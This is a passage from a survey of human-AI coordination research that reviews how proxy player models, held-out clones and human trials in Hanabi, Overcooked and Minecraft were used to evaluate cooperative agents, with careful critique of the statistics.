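Sharing a training method may matter less than sharing data. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) paired agents from several implementations of one algorithm in the cooperative card game Yokai. Agents from different implementations worked together about as well as agents from the same one. That result covers only one game and one algorithm, and the agents had not learned from records of human play.

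### Building proxies for the Hanabi challenge

The most thorough test of this kind is Dizdarević and colleagues' Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Besides the 101,096 two-player games, they collected 46,525 three-player games, all played on hanab.live using the H-group conventions, a system published by the platform's community. The players are strong, averaging 23.09 points out of 25 in the two-player games, whereas Fukushima and Puphal's separate sample from the same platform, which covers all skill levels, averages 18.52. A high score in the challenge is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with casual players.

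For each number of players, Dizdarević and colleagues built two proxies. They first cloned the human games with a recurrent network. The clones were fragile. Playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. A partner that fails so often would make a poor test, so the researchers trained each clone further by self-play, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original. The loss to be minimized was

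$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{BC}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual self-play loss for proximal policy optimization, $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the frozen clone and $\pi_\theta$ is the proxy. They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and 0.3 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

This penalty runs in the opposite direction from the one in piKL. It averages over the moves the clone would make, so it mainly penalizes a proxy for abandoning common human moves and penalizes it less for adding new ones. Suppose the clone gives a move a probability of 0.001, and the proxy raises it to 0.5 and scales down the other moves in proportion. The penalty is about 0.69 before weighting, whereas the piKL version would be about 2.8.

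The extra training made the proxies much more reliable. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, three to four points more than the clones they started from, and lost all their lives in at most 0.1% of games. The three-player proxies' scores rose from about 5 and 7 points to about 21.

Dizdarević and colleagues then checked whether the proxies still played like people:

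- On unseen two-player games, the proxies' top choice matched the human move 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. In three-player games the figures were 44% and 51%.
- Proxies and clones played well together in two-player games, though some three-player teams with two clones still often scored zero.
- People gave a hint on 47% of the two-player turns when they had a token to spend, and the proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
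- In one game that the researchers went through move by move, 88% of the proxies' moves followed the conventions.

A further experiment removed the penalty. Self-play then cut a clone's accuracy on unseen human moves from 67% to 33%. The resulting agent still scored well with copies of itself but badly with the original clone.

The proxies therefore probably kept the common conventions. It is less certain that they kept the rare ones, or that they behave like people in unfamiliar situations, where self-play filled gaps in the records. The prediction test covers only positions that people reached, and an agent could hint as often as people do while giving its hints meanings that people would not understand. But the proxies learned from over fifty times as many games as Fukushima and Puphal's clone, so they may have kept conventions that the clone lost. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the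 ultimate validation would be direct play between people and the proxies, which they leave to future work.

They published only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games and kept the remaining games and the proxies private. Entrants register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games in each setting, through an interface that hides the cards a player could not see. With free access to the proxies, entrants could train a best response to them, and the challenge would reward model exploitation. Unlimited testing alone would still expose the results to the optimizer's curse, because entrants could report the best of hundreds of agents. A thousand games are enough to measure one agent, since scores lie between 0 and 25 and the standard error of the average therefore cannot exceed 0.4 points.

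### What the scores show

The strongest initial entry was trained with Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data. The method trains an agent to interpret each past move as if a fixed, known policy had produced it. At the first level that policy is random, so a hint carries only its literal meaning. Each later level uses the previous level's policy instead, so the agent can infer a little more from hints. This leaves less room for arbitrary private conventions, so separately trained agents tend to be compatible. Dizdarević and colleagues entered a level-four agent but had only a two-player version of it.

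The table gives average scores with the proxies. The prediction loss is the cross-entropy on unseen human moves, where lower is better.

| Agent | Two-player score | Two-player prediction loss | Three-player score | Three-player prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, no human data | 21.04 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone, public games | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
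| Clone improved by self-play with a KL penalty, public games | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
| Self-play, no human data | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| Clone, public games | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |
| Best response to a clone, all games | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 7.53 |
| Proxies with each other | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 0.62 |

The two-player results are good evidence that gains made with one player model can carry over to another. The clone of the public games scored only 2.12 with the proxies, but an agent trained with that clone scored 19.41, nearly twice as much as ordinary self-play. A player model can evidently be useful for training even if it plays terribly. Off-Belief Learning still did better without any human games, so the small set of human records gave no advantage over the best method that didn't use them. The comparison is not quite fair to the clone-trained agent, because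 its network had no memory of earlier turns.

With all the data, the best response reached 22.59, almost level with the proxies' own score. The test was only partly held out, because the clone used in training and the proxies used in the test came from the same large collection of games, and each proxy began as a clone of that kind. The three-point improvement presumably reflects both better knowledge of human play and a closer match to the test partners, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

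In three-player games, the score of the best response to the public clone fell to 11.89, below that of the clone improved by self-play. A likely reason is that the agent had to practise with one or two partners that usually lost the game whatever it did. Even with all the data, the best response scored two points less than the proxies. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.62 in three-player games after Dizdarević and colleagues gave it a description of the conventions, the highest score of any agent without access to the full data. It scored 9.91 in two-player games. It played only 100 games, and much stronger models have since appeared.

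The best response was very bad at predicting people's moves. A two-player game has 20 possible moves, so a network that gave each the same probability would have a loss of $\log 20$, or about 3.0. The agent's loss of 10.82 means that it typically gave the human move a probability of around 1 in 50,000. The high loss is partly due to overconfidence, since reinforcement learning tends to push the probability of every move but the most probable one towards zero, and a single confident mismatch adds a lot to the loss. But the agent's most probable move also matched the human one only about a quarter of the time, compared with 46% for the clone.

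None of this proves that the agent was exploiting the clone. A best response is supposed to choose differently from a person when that suits its partner, for example by giving simpler hints to someone who makes mistakes. Of all the agents limited to public games, the clone predicted people best but scored worst with the proxies, much like the cloned cooks that predicted well but delivered no soups. However, people read meaning into moves, so they may misunderstand an agent that doesn't play like a person. The agent played well with the proxies even though most of its moves were not the ones a person would have made, but nobody has tested whether it would do as well with human partners.

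### A second stand-in for the same players

Later results make that question more pressing. For *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had language models write programs that play Hanabi. Each model had two hours to write a program, test it in games with copies of itself and revise it. In some runs, the model also received the beginner's level of the H-group conventions as text. The researchers then trained a recurrent network by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the program's moves. This hybrid resembles the challenge's proxies, except that the play it is trained to stay close to comes from a written description instead of recorded games.

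They tested these agents with the challenge's two-player proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a rule-based program written by the Hanabi community that follows the same conventions.

| Agent | With the proxies | With the rule-following bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level four | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 18.17 | 20.25 |
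| Hybrid based on a program by GPT-6 Astra, conventions supplied | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The hybrid did best with both partners, although it trained on no recorded human games. With the proxies, it scored about two points higher than Off-Belief Learning. These scores are not directly comparable with those on the original leaderboard, because Chirra and colleagues report the proxies' own score as 23.80 instead of 22.76.

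Off-Belief Learning scored about 20 with one test partner and more than 14 points lower with the other, although both are supposed to represent the same community. The bot may be more rigid than any person, who would notice a confused partner and start playing more carefully. Or the proxies may be too accommodating, because they learned over billions of timesteps of self-play to rescue games that human players would lose. The score with one partner did not predict the score with the other, and no human trial has shown which is closer to the score with people. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

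### Failures that an average conceals

Even with a perfect proxy, the average score can hide rare but serious mistakes. A mistake that loses 100 points but occurs in one game out of a hundred lowers the average by only one point, yet with enough users somebody will run into it every day. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for unusual inputs.

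Each test is set in one of four new Overcooked kitchens and has an obvious right behaviour. Some tests concern odd situations, such as a finished soup left on a counter, which the agent should pick up and deliver. Others concern odd partners. If the partner is carrying a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move. If the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, the agent should take over the work. Every test has several starting positions, and an agent's score is the share of attempts in which it does the right thing.

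For comparison, Knott and colleagues also measured average reward with 20 held-out partners. Ten were imitation-learned models fitted to a separate part of the human data. The other ten were hand-written planners that list the jobs to be done, choose one and walk towards it. Their behaviour can be adjusted, for example to make them pause or not give way.

No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. Among the player models themselves, the best clones and the planners fitted to human data earned similar rewards with the held-out partners, averaging 71.8 and 77.7 points respectively. But the clones passed 21% of the tests with odd situations, compared with 81% for the planners.

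The two measures also led to different conclusions about a change to training. When Knott and colleagues started practice games from situations in the human records instead of from a fresh kitchen, agents generally passed more tests. But their average reward stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with planners, so reward alone gave no reason to make the change.

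Agents that practised with ten clones and ten planners earned clearly more reward than agents that practised with twenty clones, but passed about as many tests. The whole improvement in reward came from one of the four kitchens. Knott and colleagues think the reward rose because the held-out partners were also half clones and half planners. A held-out score can therefore rise just because the training partners have become more like the test partners, even when no individual model appears in both groups.

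Knott and colleagues left situations with several reasonable responses out of these tests, and they did not show that agents that pass more tests do better with people. They had tried human partners in early experiments, but people varied so much that meaningful results would have required a very large sample.

### New partners in unfamiliar kitchens

Most Overcooked studies test the agent with a new partner but in the kitchen where it trained. Zhang and colleagues changed both the partner and the kitchen. They trained their agent and its six self-play partners, which learned without human data, across a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens.

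A simple foraging task shows why it matters to vary both goals and partners during training. Two players share a grid with two goals and score only when they stand on the same one. Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with a range of partners. Agents trained through self-play with varied goals could handle the moved goals, but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the goals and the partners were new, these self-play agents earned about half as much as agents that had trained with varied goals and varied partners.

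In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens out of their agent's training, while most of the rival agents trained in each kitchen separately. Their agent still had the highest average score when paired with agents trained separately by the same method, and also with clones of human players. The clones were trained on the 30% of Carroll and colleagues' games reserved for testing, only three to five games per kitchen, which is little data for modeling how people play. In 100 other generated kitchens, the agents trained in only one kitchen were nearly useless.

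The researchers then recruited 73 people online. Each played 200 timesteps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Zhang and colleagues' agent again scored significantly higher than every other agent in both kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

The same agent was best with both the clones and the human players, which is encouraging for held-out tests in Overcooked. But none of the six kinds of agent had trained with a model of human players, so none could have learned to exploit one clone's errors and then exploited the same errors in another. Agreement between the results with clones and with humans would be harder to achieve, and more informative, for an agent trained on the other 70% of the games.

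## Trials with human players in Overcooked and Hanabi

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested an agent that had learned from a cloned player. They measured its score with a held-out clone and then had people play with it. They also tested a self-play agent and an agent from a population of three that practised with one another. During training, they regularly replaced the worst of the three with a copy of the best that had altered training settings.

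In simulation, the clone-trained agent clearly outperformed the self-play and population agents. Those agents did very well with partners of their own type but much worse with the held-out clone, and they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The clone-trained agent came closer to the gold-standard agent, which had trained with the held-out clone.

The human trial had 60 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each played in all five kitchens, always with the same type of agent, so about 20 people tested each type. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. In some kitchens, a person paired with the clone-trained agent outscored pairs of people.

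Carroll and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. They found F(2,224) = 6.49, and a value this high would occur by chance in about two of every thousand experiments if the agents were equally good (p = .002). The clone-trained agent did significantly better than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01).

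The lead over self-play depends partly on which games are included. After inspecting the games, the researchers removed 41. In some of these the participant did nothing or the game ended early, but in many the participant seemed to be testing the agent, for instance by getting in its way. With the removed games included, F falls to 4.10 and the lead over self-play falls just short of significance (p = .06). The paper gives the overall result as p < .01, but an F of 4.10 corresponds to about .018. Real users also test agents in this way, so the analysis of all the games may better predict how the agent would perform in public. Both analyses also use games rather than people as data points, although each person played up to five, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

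### Why the gain was smaller with people

Training with a clone gave a smaller advantage with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people, unlike clones, adapt to their partner, which helps rigid self-play agents most. The difference may also arise because the researchers improved their training settings after the human trial and reran only the simulations, so the two sets of results came from slightly different agents.

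The results also varied with the quality of the player model. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones played much worse than people, the clone-trained agent had no clear lead. It did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where both the clone and the agent's training were good. In the other position, the agent had learned to leave most of the work to its partner. This pattern fits the idea that the gain depends on an accurate player model, but the evidence is weak because there were only five kitchens and the explanation came after the results.

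The agents' behaviour suggests how training with the clone helped. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with the human player until the player gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to the player's route when carrying onions.

Carroll and colleagues' planning algorithm, which was practical in only two kitchens, could fail badly when its player model was wrong. A planner built for an ideal partner did badly with the held-out clone, partly because the clone moved more slowly than the planner predicted. A planner given the held-out clone's exact policy did better. But a planner that used the other clone as its model often got stuck for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, even though both clones were trained on the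 same set of human games. Because the players were deterministic, a wrong prediction could repeat at every timestep. The random moves in reinforcement learning make such loops less likely, so the danger is probably smaller for agents trained that way.

Gessler and colleagues later played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had published. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents made no real progress when a person did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in corners, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. The agent trained with a clone also struggled. These were informal observations without counts, but they suggest that training with a clone had not prepared the agent for unusual behaviour.

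The clone may have helped because it resembled people, or only because it exposed the agent to more situations. The population agents' poor results with people are only weak evidence against the second explanation, because a population of three may be too small to test it. Agents that learn together can all end up playing the same way.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with a much more varied group of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

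1. Train 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save three versions of each: one before any training, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

Agents with different starting points may develop different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The three versions represent different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

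Training with less skilled partners was essential. With a held-out clone, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if it had trained with finished agents alone. Human players stand still much of the time, but the partner of a finished self-play agent rarely does. The number of self-play agents mattered less. Increasing it from 4 to 32 raised the score from 8.4 to 10.6, and 128 agents raised it only to 10.8.

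Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific and paid them 10 cents for each soup. Each person played 20 one-minute games with agents of every type, so the researchers could compare how the same person did with different partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the clone-trained agent or the self-play agent. The lead was 7.8 times its standard error over the clone-trained agent and 12.3 times over the self-play agent. In every kitchen, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least about as well as the others.

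The clone-trained agent also beat self-play, by 4.5 standard errors. This supports the main 2019 result with a larger sample and a separately built version of the game. But the clone-trained agent delivered no more soups than agents from a larger population, of 32, that had learned together without human data.

People's preferences were less one-sided. They narrowly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one (p = .047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the agents from the jointly trained population (p = .003), although they delivered about as many soups with either. Practice with a clone may therefore have made the agent more pleasant to play with in ways the score did not measure.

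The trial is strong evidence that an agent can learn to play Overcooked well with people without training on human games, but much weaker evidence that human games are of no use, because it compared 96 varied partners with a single clone. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of the data for that clone, while Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17 games of the same length. The 2021 paper gives the totals as 12,000 and 18,000 steps per kitchen, but only the first figure counts each player's steps separately, so the real ratio is about one to three. A population of clones fitted to more games might have done much better, and Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

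Strouse and colleagues trained their agent without human games, but used human data to help choose the design. They settled on a population of 32 self-play agents after comparing how well the agent scored with a clone of human players at different population sizes. Their method also needs a known reward, and they accept that an agent trained without human data may be a poor partner if the reward fits poorly with how people approach a task.

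### Later trials in Overcooked

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, retrained both clone-trained and Fictitious Co-Play agents and tested them with new human players. They fitted their clones to the games Carroll and colleagues had collected, and built a smaller Fictitious Co-Play population from eight self-play agents. After exclusions, 47 people played with the clone-trained agents and 24 others played with the Fictitious Co-Play agents.

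The Fictitious Co-Play agents generally scored higher, but people rated the clone-trained agents better on every question about the experience of playing with them. The 2021 preferences hinted at the same pattern. This evidence is only suggestive, because different people rated the two kinds of agent and the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards.

Forced Coordination was an exception, where the clone-trained agents scored higher. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that this is because of the untrained partners that make up a third of a Fictitious Co-Play population. These partners add variety, but they make the task in this kitchen nearly impossible, so agents earn almost no reward when practicing with them.

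The study mainly aimed to test a different agent design, in which one network, the manager, chooses the next job, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another, the worker, carries out the movements. The researchers trained this two-level agent with each kind of partner. The table shows its average score with three artificial test partners: a self-play agent, a held-out clone and a player that moved at random.

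| Partners in training | Ordinary agent | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human players | 102.5 | 151.6 |
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 133.0 | 157.0 |

The Fictitious Co-Play agent led by about 30 points with the ordinary design and by about 5 with the two-level design, so the choice of training partners mattered much less with the better design. When playing with people, too, each two-level agent scored significantly higher than the ordinary agent trained with the same partners.

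Model exploitation may explain part of the difference. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warn that an ordinary agent can pick up odd habits that happen to suit its training partner, such as holding back an onion until the partner stands in a particular spot, facing a particular way. The two-level agent has less chance to learn such habits, because the manager cannot control individual movements and the worker's reward does not depend on what its partner does. But the design also helped agents that never trained with a clone, so it must have other benefits.

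Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also collected published scores for several methods and adjusted them to the same game length. Fictitious Co-Play scored 157 with a human proxy but 119 with people, while PECAN scored 105 with a proxy and 134 with people. Research groups used different proxies, participants and experimental designs, so these figures don't measure how inaccurate any one proxy is, but they are a reason not to rank methods by proxy scores alone.

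### What replaced the 2021 agent

Later work also found weaknesses in Fictitious Co-Play. In simulations with partners that did only certain jobs, *PopGen* (2026) found that Fictitious Co-Play agents concentrated on plating soup and did little when their partner was already doing that. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* attributes the method's poor results in another version of the kitchen to self-play partners that had learned similar policies despite different random starting points.

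Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, looked for difficult partners instead of relying on chance. They trained a network on games between artificial agents so that it could imitate many styles of play, and then froze it. During the agent's training, a second network searched these styles for a partner $h$ with a large regret,

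$$J(h,h) - J(\pi,h),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Regret is high when the partner does well with a copy of itself but badly with the agent. A partner that sabotages every game has no regret to offer, because it also fails with its own copy. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their agent did better with human partners than five earlier methods.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 human trial, a Fictitious Co-Play agent was also among those that lost to their agent, which had trained in many different kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had wondered in 2019 whether self-play agents would work better with people if they trained in arbitrary kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues later found that they did, even without varied partners. This makes it more plausible that much of the benefit of training with the clone in 2019 came from exposing the agent to new situations.

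Most newer trials don't include an agent trained with a clone, so they provide little evidence about the value of human data. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compared three other kinds of agent in a study with 30 participants. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) did the same in a burrito kitchen where players could see only part of the game. The best methods without human data have improved since 2021, but these trials didn't apply the same improvements to clone-trained agents. The 2025 trial of two-level agents came closest to a fair comparison, and in it the gap between training with clones and training with artificial partners almost disappeared.

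Clones, like most artificial partners, do not adapt to the agent. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) addressed this limit in *NestRL*. In their version of Overcooked, two players must make one of three salads together without agreeing in advance which one. The researchers first trained partners to adapt to simple players with fixed preferences, then froze these adaptive partners and trained the final agent with them. The agent usually learned to commit to a salad first and let its partner follow.

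Twenty-five people each played two rounds of five games with this agent and two rounds with PACE, a rival agent trained with fixed partners. They completed 79.6% of games with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Their success rate rose during a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. The two agents also differed in design, but in simulation the same training raised PACE's success with unfamiliar adaptive partners from 56% to 83%. The sample was small, and the task rewards the kind of adjustment the method teaches. Still, the result supports the suspicion from 2019 that training only with partners that never adapt puts an agent at a disadvantage.

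A team's score also reveals little about how the team divided the work. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an Overcooked study in which the joint score of a person and an agent stayed level from game to game while the number of soups each delivered changed. A skilled agent can therefore keep the score high whether or not it is a good partner, which is another reason to take people's ratings seriously.

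### A Hanabi agent trained with a clone of one person

Hanabi players depend more on shared conventions than Overcooked players do, so human data should matter more in Hanabi. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held a contest for agents that could play Hanabi with people they had never played with before. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which was trained with a model that imitated Kantack's own play.

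The clone was much simpler than a typical neural network. It scored each possible move on twelve factors, such as the chance that a card is playable or that a discard is safe, and chose the move with the highest weighted total,

$$\text{value}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i\, f_i(a),$$

where $f_i(a)$ is usually the probability that move $a$ has a certain effect and $w_i$ is the importance of that effect. If playing a good card has a weight of 1 and a safe discard a weight of 0.1, a card with a 50% chance of being playable is worth 0.5, more than a certain safe discard. Kantack chose the clone's weights to match 376 of his own decisions, and it reproduced 64.2% of them. He then looked for a second set of weights that scored well when paired with the clone. This second version became Cyclone.

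The changes in the weights make sense for a human partner. Cyclone gave a weight of 10 to its partner playing a good card, compared with the clone's 1.5. It avoided hints that pointed to a single unplayable card, which the clone gave without any penalty. It was also less likely to treat a card its partner had singled out as playable, since people sometimes single out unplayable cards. This design left little room for model exploitation, because an agent with only a few adjustable weights could hardly develop an elaborate code that worked only with the clone.

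Cyclone averaged 16.5 points over at least 49 games with a pool of 21 people. This was about four points more than an entry based on Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data. At the time, it was the highest average Kantack knew of for any agent playing with people. During development, however, Cyclone had averaged more than 20 with two human players. Such scores therefore depend heavily on who is playing, and a test with two people can establish little.

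A clone of one person can evidently help an agent play with others, at least when the clone captures general habits and not personal quirks. But the contest does not show how much of Cyclone's success came from the clone. Intermediate Hanabi players had helped choose the twelve factors, five of which concerned a common human convention about singling out cards. Kantack also trained a version of Cyclone by self-play with the same factors. In simulation it averaged 20.6 with a copy of itself, slightly more than the clone-trained version's 20.1, but he reports no contest results for it. The hand-written knowledge of human conventions could therefore account for most of Cyclone's lead.

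### Hanabi with 240,000 human games

In 2022, Hu and colleagues used far more data, roughly 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, and kept every game regardless of quality. They compared their full piKL agent, which used a KL penalty in training and an additional search during play, with an agent trained as a plain best response to a clone.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the plain best response was overfitting because it averaged 23.19 points with a clone that scored only 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. The piKL agent averaged a similar 22.99 to 23.34, but with much stronger player models as partners.

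The clone also played more consistently than the people it imitated, who averaged 15.88 in the recorded games. In evaluation it always made the move to which it assigned the highest probability, which removed many occasional mistakes. An agent's score with this clone would therefore probably overstate its score with ordinary players, even if the agent did not exploit flaws in the clone.

In the first human trial, 56 testers of varying skill each played one game with the plain best response, one with the piKL agent and one with a human expert, in random order. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Players could not chat, and the agents paused before moving so that testers could not easily recognize them. A team that lost all three lives scored zero. The table gives average scores and standard errors.

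| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the piKL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The data only weakly support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that both agents outperformed the human experts. The agents led by 2.2 and 2.6 points, and each difference has a standard error of almost 2 points if we treat the games as independent. Every tester played with all three partners, so a comparison within each tester might be more precise, but the paper does not report one. The clearest result is that expert testers scored about six points more with another expert than with the plain best response.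 Experts share conventions that neither the agents nor most other players know well, which may also explain why the experts did so badly with beginners.

The trial does not show which agent is better. The piKL agent led by 0.45 points, but the two newcomers account for 0.36 of that. Without them, the averages would be 17.4 and 17.3. Hanabi scores vary so much from game to game that the usual 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference would require about 1,400 games with each agent.

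Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second trial in which experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 21.21 points over 111 games with the plain best response and 22.23 over 113 games with the piKL agent (p = .097). They reached the maximum score in 22.5% of games with the plain best response and 31.9% with the piKL agent (p = .058).

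Both p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, to about .19 and .12. Repeated games by the same expert are also not independent, which makes the results even less certain. The piKL agent may well be better with experts, and a one-point gain is worthwhile so close to the maximum of 25, but there is still a real possibility of no difference. The trial also could not show which part of the method helped, because the budget was too small to test each part separately.

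These results do not show that the plain best response exploited the clone much. Its average fell from 23.19 with the clone to 16.73 with the mixed group of testers, but the piKL agent's fell almost as far, from about 23 to 17.18. Most of the fall must come from causes that affect both agents, such as weaker partners, unfamiliar conventions and the rule that a lost game scores zero. The plain best response scored only two points lower with experts than with the clone, so any tricks it had learned that worked only with the clone did not prevent it from playing well with people.

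### Whether Hanabi agents need human games

Hu and colleagues did not have people play with any agent trained without human data, because such agents averaged only about 16 points with a slightly stronger clone, compared with about 23 for their own. But agents trained with a clone have an obvious advantage when tested with a similar one. Kantack notes that an earlier agent trained without human games averaged 15.8 with members of a board game club. That is close to the 2022 scores of 16.73 and 17.18, but the players were different, and the earlier test let teams keep their points after losing all three lives.

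Kantack's contest is the only one of these Hanabi trials in which the same people played with both kinds of agent. The clone-trained agent won clearly, but it had human conventions written into its design. Chirra and colleagues' later hybrid agent played well with the Hanabi challenge's proxies despite being trained without any recorded human games. Hanabi agents seem to need some knowledge of human conventions, but they may be able to get it from either a rulebook or thousands of games. A trial in which people play with both that hybrid and a best response to a well-trained clone would test this directly.

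## A building assistant trained with simulated Minecraft players

In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players know the team's goal, but an assistant often has to work it out from what a person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this harder case in the building game Minecraft. The person has a blueprint of a house, and the assistant helps by placing and breaking blocks without seeing the blueprint.

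They model the task as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward but only the person knows the goal behind it. The game draws a goal $g$ from a distribution $p(g)$ and shows it to the person. The person's policy $h(b \mid s,g)$ depends on that goal, while the assistant's policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ depends only on $x$, the history of the game so far. The expected total reward is

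$$J(\pi,h) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t;g)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. As in the other games, the researchers train the assistant as a best response to a player model $\hat h$.

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, and this one has about $10^{400}$. The building site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. The goals are houses that people built for an earlier project, and the researchers held some out for testing. Both players generally gain a point when a change brings the site closer to the goal house, and they lose a point when a change is wrong.

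### Why ordinary training produced an idle assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant alongside a cloned player, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked. The cloned player alone completed 70.8% of a house and placed or broke 200 blocks. When it worked with the assistant, the pair completed 71.6%, but the cloned player still placed or broke 203 blocks and the assistant built 0.0% of the house.

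The scoring helps explain this. If a building move has probability $q$ of being right, it is worth about $q - (1-q) = 2q-1$ points, so it loses points on average when $q$ is below one half. An untrained assistant chooses among ten block types and hundreds of locations, so nearly all its guesses are wrong. It learns that building loses points before it learns to recognize what the person is building. The shared reward also makes learning harder, because many of the points come from the person's moves, which the assistant affects only indirectly.

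The researchers removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own building moves, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. Together, these changes raised the assistant's share of the house slightly, to 7.2%.

Assistance games are also hard in theory. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give efficient algorithms for repeated assistance games whose joint reward approaches $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible. They prove that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. Their method specifies how both the human and the assistant learn, so it doesn't show how to help people who don't follow such an algorithm.

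### Predicting the goal and planning with it

AssistanceZero, the method that gives the paper its name, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through self-play and search. A recurrent network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each move the assistant might make;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
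- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a probability for each move the person might make next.

To choose a move, the program searches through possible continuations. It tries a move $a$ for the assistant, draws a move $b$ for the person from the network's predictions, and works out the resulting situation. It does not know the true goal, so it averages the reward over the goals it considers possible:

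$$\hat r(x,a,b) = \sum_g \hat p(g \mid x')\, r(s,a,b;g),$$

where $x'$ is the history after both moves. The program runs 100 such simulations for each move in training and 20 when playing with people, about as many as its graphics processor can manage in real time.

The simulator stores the true blueprint and every move, so the network can learn to predict both by supervised learning. This teaches it about goals even in games where the assistant builds nothing. But prediction alone was not enough, since adding a similar goal-prediction task to PPO did not produce its best assistant. The search uses the predictions to find better moves, which the network learns to imitate. After training, the network did just as well without the search.

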